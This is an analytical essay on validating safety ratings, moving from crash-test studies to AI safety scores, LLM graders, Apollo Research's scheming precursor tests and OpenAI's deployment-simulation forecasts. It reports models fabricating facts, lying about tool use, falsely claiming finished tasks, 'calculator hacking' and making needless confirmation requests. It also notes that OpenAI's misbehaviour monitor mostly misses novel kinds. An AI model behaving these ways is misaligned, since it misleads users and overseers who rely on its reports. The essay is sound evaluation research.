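The rate of neck injury was 15% lower in good seats than in poor ones, and the rate of lasting neck injury was 35% lower. But acceptable seats had the highest rate of neck injury, and marginal seats had a slightly lower rate of lasting injury than good ones. Chance probably explains part of this inconsistency. IIHS's *Good head restraints reduce injuries by 11 percent* (2015) covers a much larger sample of more than 600,000 rear impacts, in which the grades fell into the expected order. Injury claims were 11% less frequent for good seats than for poor ones, 4.4% less frequent for acceptable seats and 3.7% less frequent for marginal ones. But the database didn't record who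 in the car was hurt or what the injury was, so the outcome was less specific than in the smaller study.

By 2015, 95% of new models had good head restraint ratings, but neck injuries continued. Edwards (2023), in *Virtual testing will help us chart a new course in neck injury*, noted that injury rates still varied widely among vehicles with good ratings. IIHS had dropped the old test in 2022 and used insurance claims to design a new one. IIHS (2026) reports that its engineers tested the seats of 36 recent models at three speeds and looked for measurements that correlated with the models' claim rates. Only four of the first 18 small SUVs in the new test earned a good rating.

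IIHS found that the time before the dummy's head touched the restraint and the acceleration of the vertebra at the base of the neck both predicted American claim rates at the higher impact speed. In Sweden, Kullgren and colleagues had found that neither measurement correlated with permanent impairment at any of their three test speeds. The two findings may both be right, because the outcomes, test speeds and cars were all different. A seat feature that prevents a week of soreness may do little for someone whose pain lasts for years. With 52 impairments, the Swedish study could also have missed a real relationship.

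The new IIHS test still needs checking against claims for vehicles outside the group of 36 seats that IIHS used to design it. Anyone who compares many measurements with the claims for 36 seats will find some that match by luck, so the new ratings may fit those claims without predicting injuries in other vehicles.

### Careful manufacturers and careful drivers

Lie and Tingvall had warned that manufacturers with high safety standards tend to do well in tests anyway. If so, the ratings could predict injuries without measuring anything that prevents them. This might not matter to a buyer, since the better-rated car would still be safer, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator, because pushing a careless manufacturer to raise its score might not save anyone. The ratings could also predict injuries because careful drivers chose well-rated cars, even if those cars were no safer.

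To control for differences between drivers, Harless and Hoffer studied vehicle lines that NHTSA had tested more than once and checked whether deaths changed when the rating did. The same kinds of people tend to buy successive versions of a car, and the same company makes them, so a lasting difference between brands or their customers can't explain the result. Among passenger cars, they still found large and statistically significant differences in the risk of death between five-star versions and those with one to four stars. A smaller set of repeated IIHS tests gave similar results for cars.

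This is the best evidence against the objection, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version. The comparison rules out the explanation that the manufacturer was always careful, but the manufacturer may have become more careful with the new model. A company that redesigns a car for a better rating may improve the brakes, belts and structure at the same time.

Crashes that a test doesn't represent offer another check. If good side ratings were only a sign of a careful company or a cautious owner, vehicles with those ratings should have fewer deaths in every kind of crash, and to a large extent they did. Teoh and Lund found that, per registered vehicle, deaths of people sitting next to the struck side were 68% lower in vehicles rated good than in those rated poor. Deaths in other kinds of crash were also 53% to 65% lower, with the largest of these reductions in rear impacts, which have little in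 common with a side test.

Teoh and Lund replied that a stronger passenger compartment helps in many kinds of crash, and that death rates followed the grades less consistently outside side impacts. Vehicles rated marginal had slightly more deaths in frontal crashes per registered vehicle than those rated poor. Their explanation is reasonable, but cautious owners or better crash avoidance would produce similar numbers.

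Their counts allow a stricter comparison that removes differences in how much or how carefully people drive, as long as those differences affect all types of crash equally. For every 100 deaths in other crashes, vehicles rated good had 19 deaths next to the struck side and vehicles rated poor had 25, a difference of 26% that is too large to put down to chance. This probably understates the protection that the side ratings measured, because it doesn't count lives that the stronger structure saved in other crashes. The 68% is probably an overestimate, because it includes the effects of everything else that was different about vehicles rated good and their owners.

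Back-seat injuries raise the same doubt about NHTSA's stars. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Association Between NCAP Ratings and Real-world Rear Seat Occupant Risk of Injury* gives preliminary results from 18,218 crashed vehicles. Among belted people in the back, 1.4% had at least a moderate injury in cars with five stars for the driver in the frontal test, against 2.6% in cars with fewer stars, even though that test had no dummy in the back. The side test did have one, but injury rates barely differed by its passenger stars (1.6% against 1.8%). The study counted injuries in all types of crash, which would dilute the effect of a side rating but can't explain why the frontal stars predicted injuries in a seat the frontal test didn't cover. Either the structure that protects the driver also protects the people behind, or the five-star cars were better in ways the test didn't measure.

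Careful manufacturers and owners probably account for part of the link between ratings and injuries, perhaps a large part in comparisons per registered vehicle, but the Folksam data suggest that they don't account for all of it. A manufacturer that cared about safety in general should have reduced whiplash as well as severe injuries, yet in the early Euro NCAP years drivers of cars with more stars had no fewer slight injuries. The improvement was concentrated in the severe injuries that the tests addressed.

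### Trucks, pedestrians and weak results

Harless and Hoffer, economists at Virginia Commonwealth University, applied the same method to trucks and found no evidence that either frontal test predicted driver deaths. Trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates, on average, than trucks with the best, according to the university's announcement, *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007). Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS result because few truck lines had repeated tests. The tests may have failed to predict truck drivers' deaths because a heavy truck usually hits something lighter than itself, which the barrier test doesn't represent. The failure counts against the idea that careful companies fully explain the link between test scores and driver deaths, since many of the same companies make both cars and trucks.

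The outcome a study measures can weaken a crash test's predictions as much as the vehicles it includes. *U.S. Consumer Crash Test Results and Injury Risk in Police-Reported Crashes* (Newstead, Farmer and colleagues, 2002) compared the NHTSA and IIHS frontal tests with injury risks from police reports in three American states. The comparison covered dummy readings for each body region and how well the vehicle's structure held up. Neither test alone correlated significantly with injury risk. Combining the overall ratings from both tests gave a stronger but still weak relationship.

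Newstead, Farmer and colleagues thought the police reports were the likely cause, because the reports describe injuries in far less detail than a dummy's sensors do. Other data support this explanation, which would be unconvincing alone because anyone can blame the records when a test fails. Researchers have found clearer relationships for deaths, which police are unlikely to misclassify, and for the disability risks that Folksam calculated from detailed claims.

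Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores have predicted injury severity fairly well, though not on every measure. *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014) compared the scores with the injuries of about 1,200 pedestrians in Sweden. Depending on the measure of severity, serious outcomes were 20% to 56% less common with high-scoring cars than with low-scoring ones. The reduction was significant on every measure except injuries of AIS level 3 or higher. The largest reduction, 80% to 90%, was in head injuries that led to permanent impairment.

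The same study included about 2,000 cyclists, although the pedestrian score was not designed for them. High-scoring cars injured cyclists less severely than medium-scoring cars did, but medium-scoring cars were no better than low-scoring ones. A cyclist is higher up than a pedestrian when struck and may land on a different part of the car, which may explain why the score only partly predicted how severely cyclists were injured.

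NHTSA's frontal star ratings predicted driver deaths in cars but not in trucks. Euro NCAP's early star ratings predicted severe injuries but not neck injuries, which disabled more people. Researchers therefore have to validate each test separately for each outcome and class of vehicle.

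## What AI safety scores measure before release

AI developers have no instrument like the sensors that measure forces on a crash-test dummy, so they have to decide what to count. Test designers choose the prompts, which version of the model to test, what counts as an unacceptable response and how to average the results. Each choice can change the score, and some can change which of two models looks safer.

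### From prompts to a published score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a typical set of scores. A grader checked the model's responses to challenging prompts against OpenAI's policy for each category, such as harassment or self-harm. The published score is the share of responses that did not break the policy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.993 for nonviolent illegal behaviour, 0.959 for self-harm and 0.822 for harassment.

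The harassment score means that 17.8% of the responses to those prompts broke the policy. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic. When it replayed conversations sampled from recent use, it estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might violate the harassment policy. This rate is about 300 times lower, partly because it covers responses to every kind of request.

Prompts that older models failed also tend to make a new model look safer than it is, because they may miss weaknesses that only the new model has. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes attack prompts that other AI models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them than Astra. Astra's higher score is good evidence that OpenAI fixed known problems, but weaker evidence that Astra has fewer problems overall.

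OpenAI ran the Astra tests on challenging prompts without safeguards, because it wanted the model's own behaviour to be acceptable. That is sensible for finding flaws, but it can exaggerate the difference between models. In one group of tests, models worked in realistic office software where they could leak data or make unauthorised purchases. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting and is on by default for users. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Sol's rate fell from 5.5 times Astra's to 2.7 times. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did slightly worse than Sol without the policy (19.7%) and slightly better with it (7.2%), though differences that small could be due to chance.

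Anthropic releases one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair lists which form was used in each test. In the standard tests of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. When Anthropic repeated the tests on claude.ai, its chat site, the safety instructions there improved the model's responses.

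Scores also depend on what is counted. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response. In some attack tests, a model passes only if it resists every one of several attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass a test of 15 attempts only 86% of the time.

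Scores from different system cards are seldom comparable. OpenAI attributes this to changes in its policies, graders and test data. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after releasing the model, because it had misconfigured the test. To compare several years of scores with several years of harm, a researcher would have to rerun the old models on one fixed test with the same grader.

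### When the grader is wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, which means the share of responses graded as hateful rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text that contained prohibited content. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, so the grader had marked acceptable responses as failures. OpenAI left the score in its table and explained it in a footnote.

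OpenAI found this error because the score looked bad. When a grader passes unacceptable responses, the score is high, so the developer has much less reason to check for errors.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats an AI grader like an imperfect medical test. Let θ be the true share of good responses, q1 the chance that the grader passes a good response, and q0 the chance that it fails a bad one. The expected score is then

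p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Take a grader that wrongly fails 10% of good responses and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. A model with 95% good responses would score 87%, and one with 50% would score 60%. The grader underrates the better model, overrates the worse one and shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 27. If people label a sample of responses by hand, the developer can estimate the grader's error rates and work backwards:

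θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator measures the grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.6 for the grader in the example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can get much worse as this number falls. In the formula above, the estimate's variance is inversely proportional to the square of the denominator, so a grader at 0.6 gives nearly three times the variance of a perfect one. A correction can even rank two models in the wrong order, for example if it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models when they differ.

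OpenAI suspected unequal mistakes of this kind in GPT-5.5's results for fabricated facts. The estimated rate of fabrication had risen since GPT-5.4, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might be causing false alarms, and more for one model than for the other. It reported the rise and promised to investigate.

False alarms distort the reported rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 56 of every 100,000 responses violate the harassment policy, and that a grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of the acceptable responses. Those 999 or so false alarms would make the reported rate about 19 times the true one. On challenging prompts, where nearly 18% of responses are bad, the same grader's false alarms would add less than one percentage point to the reported rate. A grader that is good enough for challenging prompts can therefore be useless for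 measuring rates in ordinary use.

Graders also miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to rate misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69% of attempts. OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour by removing each known kind from the monitor's instructions in turn. Fewer than half of the severity 3 cases still got a 3, although 95% got at least a 2. Misbehaviour of a kind missing from the instructions would therefore mostly be rated below the level that people usually review.

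Hand-labelling cannot solve all of this, because people disagree about what is safe. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described the difficulty of getting raters to agree on safety concepts. They were also unsure how to deal with persistent doubts about whether results carry over to real use. Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, but agreement figures from other work suggest they are real. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate chatbots' answers to American teenagers in distress. The grader's labels exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a 30-item sample. Most disagreements arose because the expert inferred something beyond the explicit wording.

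### How averages mislead

Even with a perfect grader, evaluators must decide how to combine failures on different kinds of prompts. Suppose model X fails on 10% of type A prompts and 2% of type B prompts, while model Y fails on 4% and 6%. On a test with equal numbers of each type, X fails on 6% of prompts and Y on 5%, so Y looks safer.

Suppose that in every 10,000 real requests, type A occurs once and type B 20 times. X produces 0.10 failures of type A and 0.40 of type B, or 0.50 in total. Y produces 0.04 and 1.20, or 1.24 in total. Y looked slightly safer in the test, but in use it fails about two and a half times as often as X. The grading was correct, but type A made up a far larger share of the test than it does of real requests.

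Yu and colleagues propose correcting for this by multiplying two numbers for each kind of request:

(1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Both sources and the models are old by now, but the figures contain a reversal like the one above. The table compares Claude 3 Opus with the smaller of two Llama 3 models. Its last two columns give the expected number of harmful requests each model would answer per 10,000 requests of all kinds.

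| Kind of request | Requests per 10,000 | Opus refuses | Llama refuses | Opus answers | Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | 97.8% | 90.0% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 14 | 91.0% | 82.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Violence and extremism | 79 | 82.8% | 79.3% | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Sexual content | 593 | 68.8% | 80.2% | 185.0 | 117.4 |
| Average or total | 691 | 85.1% | 82.9% | 200 | 137 |

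Opus has the higher average refusal rate and does better in three of the four categories. It still answers about 46% more harmful requests, because it does worse on sexual content, by far the most common category. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models. It does so within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together, as it does in their data.

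The totals depend on two assumptions. The first is that WildChat is a fair sample of all chatbot use, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge it is not. The second is that the sexual requests in the benchmark resemble those that people send. If real requests are milder, many of the 185 that Opus would answer might be harmless. NHTSA's weights for crash types have a firmer basis because they draw on records of real injuries.

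Severity should count as well as frequency. If one type A failure did as much harm as 14 type B failures, model Y would again be slightly safer than model X. Crash researchers can take such weights from the Abbreviated Injury Scale and from follow-up data on disability. AI developers mostly have nothing comparable. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

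### One score, several behaviours

Weighting by category assumes that the score within each category measures one kind of behaviour, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five sets of test prompts into one score. Four of the sets seemed to measure refusal. On three of those four, the 81 models had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. Those three sets were no longer much help in identifying safer models, which is the usual reason for replacing a test.

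The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67, so Stewart and colleagues could examine which models passed which of its prompts. They borrowed a method that psychologists use to check exams. If a single tendency to refuse explains all the results, each AI model needs only one number, θ, for the strength of that tendency. Each prompt has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a pass is

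1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose θ equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Stewart and colleagues fitted this formula and several alternatives to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one θ per model had an average squared error of 0.096. The error fell to 0.078 when they gave each model three separate numbers: one for direct harmful requests, one for harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

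Scores on the direct and longer requests were closely related, with a correlation of 0.79. Copyright scores correlated less strongly with the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, not on whether the model classifies the request as harmful. Even when they left out the copyright scores, two numbers predicted the remaining results somewhat better than one.

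A single score can also create apparent differences between companies. OpenAI models passed 13 HarmBench prompts at clearly different rates from Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on a separate score for each of the three kinds of request, only one prompt still showed a clear difference. The companies' models may still differ in real ways, because the separate scores could already reflect those differences.

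The audit covers one benchmark and depends on two AI graders, and it doesn't establish that the true number of behaviours is three. A score that mixes behaviours can still predict harm. The overall IIHS side rating predicted deaths even though the dummy's torso readings seemed to add little. But a buyer who cares about, say, dangerous chemistry should not pay for a model whose HarmBench score is high because it has memorised fewer song lyrics.

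Scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are even less interchangeable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. In one, models judged whether recorded actions were unsafe. In another, agents had to read material containing hidden malicious instructions, and in the third, they were asked to carry out harmful tasks. The median rank correlation between the measures compared across benchmarks was 0.22, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

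The smallest Llama model in the study had the best score on the harmful tasks, 0.89, but it resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions and recognised only 4% of the safe recordings as safe. Its high score may reflect incompetence, because the harmful-task benchmark gives credit for every part of a task that the agent fails to complete, whether or not it refused.

The judging benchmark's main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe recording. It combines the share of unsafe recordings that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the recordings are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe recording and is right 52.7% of the time, so it scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe recordings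 to some extent.

### When one test cannot predict another

Low agreement between tests of different behaviours is unsurprising, and Wang and colleagues don't treat it as a fault. Low agreement is more worrying when a developer built one test to give early warning of what the other measures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, checked one such pair of its own tests in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025).

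In May 2024 Apollo Research built tests of two abilities it thought a model would need for scheming, which means pursuing its own goal by deceiving its developers or users. The abilities were reasoning about itself and keeping track of what someone else knows. That December Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models on both sets of tests, 100 times per test, with easy, medium and hard versions that gave the model progressively less help.

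Apollo Research tested whether a low score on the early tests could rule out a high score on the scheming tests. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds, one for each kind of test, at each level of difficulty. With some pairs, the early tests rarely missed a model that reached the scheming threshold, but often only because that threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. With many of the more useful pairs, the early tests did miss models. Apollo Research also fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from early scores, but these explained little of the variation. The easy versions of the early tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading.

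The hard versions probably failed because many of them required one unexpected insight. Even very capable models often missed it and scored zero, so a low score was a poor measure of their other abilities. Apollo Research also suspected a problem with its scheming tests, since they measured a mix of a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to do so. The early scores correlated at 0.82 with the models' general ability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming scores.

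Apollo Research called the predictive power "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing the dangerous ability directly where possible. It presented the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper. Both sets of tests were small, and the models are long out of date. But the comparison favored the tests in one respect, because Apollo Research could see in hindsight which versions predicted best, whereas in May 2024 it would have had to guess.

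A failure like this rules out using the early test as a substitute for the later one, but it doesn't show that either test fails to predict harm in the field. If two tests each correlate at r with the same harm, their correlation with each other must be at least 2r² − 1. Two tests that correlate at 0.22 with each other could therefore both correlate at 0.7 with that harm, which would make each a useful predictor, though they couldn't both exceed 0.78. They might also predict different harms, as when one crash test predicts severe injuries and another predicts whiplash.

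Agreement between tests is limited evidence that they are valid, because both may reflect general ability or share a grader's mistakes. OpenAI recommends a newer version of HealthBench, aimed at clinicians, partly because gains on it have predicted gains on other tests that OpenAI had held back much better. That helps OpenAI choose between tests, but it doesn't show whether patients fare better when the score goes up.

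## Forecasts of model misbehaviour checked against real traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a test to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often they did in real use. For language models, this is the closest equivalent so far to checking star ratings against real crashes, although the study measured misbehaviour rather than harm.

### Replaying old conversations

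Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is almost ready. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and have GPT-5.4 write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers then settle on a list of categories, with written grading instructions for each, and a grader labels the responses. If it labels 25 responses in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is that same rate. After GPT-5.4 is released, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of its real responses.

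The simulation covers only one response per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Of the 20 categories, 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but for GPT-5.4 the researchers committed to numbers before looking at the outcome.

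The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive requests, so the measured rates may not hold for all of ChatGPT.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses some kind of harassment, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. Crash studies don't have this problem because police officers record injuries independently of the dummy's measurements. The OpenAI study therefore tests whether a model behaves in replayed conversations as it does in real ones, and relies on earlier checks of the graders.

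A forecast is worth making only if it beats ones that take less work, and Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two such baselines. The challenging-prompts baseline uses the scores that OpenAI already publishes in its system cards. If the new model fails on more of the challenging prompts than the old one did, this baseline predicts a rise in real misbehaviour. The previous-rate baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did in real use. It requires no testing of the new model, so a test that can't beat it adds little to what the developer already knew about how common each misbehaviour will be.

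### Which way the rates moved

Challenging-prompt scores exist for nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of real responses that helped with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation had predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3, but the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The simulation got the direction of change wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by a third, but the real rate rose by two thirds, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The failure rate on the challenging prompts also fell in this case.

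The score of 12 to 7 makes the challenging prompts look somewhat worse than they were. Three of their six misses concerned extremism. Every model had passed every challenging prompt on extremism, so the scores were tied, and Williams and colleagues counted a tie as wrong. That is defensible, since a test that every model passes is no use as a warning. But extremist responses were also very rare in real traffic, never above five per 100,000, so their measured rates rest on few cases. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two right.

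In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

Before a release, the developer knows only how much the simulation predicts each rate will change, not how much it will actually change. Going by the published rates for these nine categories, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten. Both exceptions were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter. It also predicted that graphic violence would fall by more than 40%, but the rate hardly changed. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but developers can't yet assume that a large predicted improvement will occur.

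The method compares a simulation of the old model with one of the new, so it can get the direction of a change right even when its rates are wrong. For harassment, the simulated rate fell from 34.2 with GPT-5.1 to 29.2 with GPT-5.2, while the real rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0. Both simulated rates were about half the real ones, so the errors largely cancelled out in the comparison.

### How close the forecasts came

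OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. The table shows nine of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in responses per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
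| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools was the most impressive. The real rate more than tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this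 large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running their audit on a simulation of that release. However, this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 forecasts, one for each of the 20 categories in each of three releases. Most of this correlation comes from differences between kinds of misbehaviour, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, a factor of almost 150, while the typical category changed by a factor of only about 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Someone who knew nothing about the new model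 could have achieved most of the correlation just by knowing that ChatGPT invents facts far more often than it produces extremist propaganda. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates is 0.88 for the published forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

We can check whether the forecasts captured what was new about GPT-5.4 by comparing the predicted changes from GPT-5.2's real rates with the actual changes. The correlation between them, calculated from the same published figures, is about 0.4, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Both numbers may be a little too high, because any error in a GPT-5.2 rate shifts the predicted and actual changes in the same direction. Still, a correlation of 0.7 would mean that the simulation predicted a good part of what changed, apart from calculator hacking, where the forecast was very far off.

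### The forecast that needs no test

Williams and colleagues preregistered their main hypothesis, that deployment simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous-rate baseline, but the results did not support it.

To score a forecast p for one category, they took the number of sampled responses N and the number K that the grader labelled as misbehaviour, and calculated

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

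Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when p equals the actual rate K/N. They subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's in each of the 20 categories and averaged the differences. The simulation scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. To test whether the average could be due to chance, they reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result (a p-value of 0.66).

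Three categories largely determined that average, because this formula penalises errors more heavily when the behaviour is common. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted strongly against the simulation, and lying about tools counted strongly for it. The other 17 categories almost cancelled out. Because so much depended on three categories, one release wasn't enough to demonstrate that simulation is better than assuming that nothing will change, or to rule it out.

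Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter most. Its forecast was closer than the previous rate to the real rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. But grouping the categories by size of change favours the simulation, because the previous-rate baseline assumes no change. The baseline is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second.

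The simulation might give better forecasts if it were combined with the previous model's real rate. For harassment, the simulated rate fell by about 3% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the forecast of 36.5 was. This is one example chosen in hindsight, and only new releases could show whether the combination works in general.

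The second hypothesis was that simulation would forecast real misbehaviour rates more accurately than the challenging prompts. To convert results on those prompts into forecasts, Williams and colleagues plotted three earlier models' failure rates on them against the models' real misbehaviour rates in each category, using logarithmic scales for both, and fitted a straight line. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the conversion also fails when a model does too well on the test. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about nonviolent wrongdoing, so the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

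How convincing the simulation's win looks depends on which version of the analysis one reads. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. They then found two mistakes. One was in the challenging-prompt estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. The p-values for the three versions were as follows:

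| Version | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either baseline. The forecasts revised after the release clearly beat the challenging prompts at first, but two corrections reduced that to a narrow win, with the simulation ahead in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. Both corrections hurt their own method, so there is little reason to suspect them of biasing the analysis in their favour. The revision after release is a more serious weakness, because GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks and people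 at OpenAI may have had a general idea of how it was behaving. The team could not, however, adjust the simulation to match the real rates, which were kept hidden.

### Simulated tools and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works, or because users start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one more simulation. After the release, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

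forecast / actual = (forecast / replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic / actual)

The first factor compares the same model in the same simulated environment on old and new conversations, so it reflects the change in traffic. The second compares simulated and real responses to the same traffic, so it reflects flaws in the simulation. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

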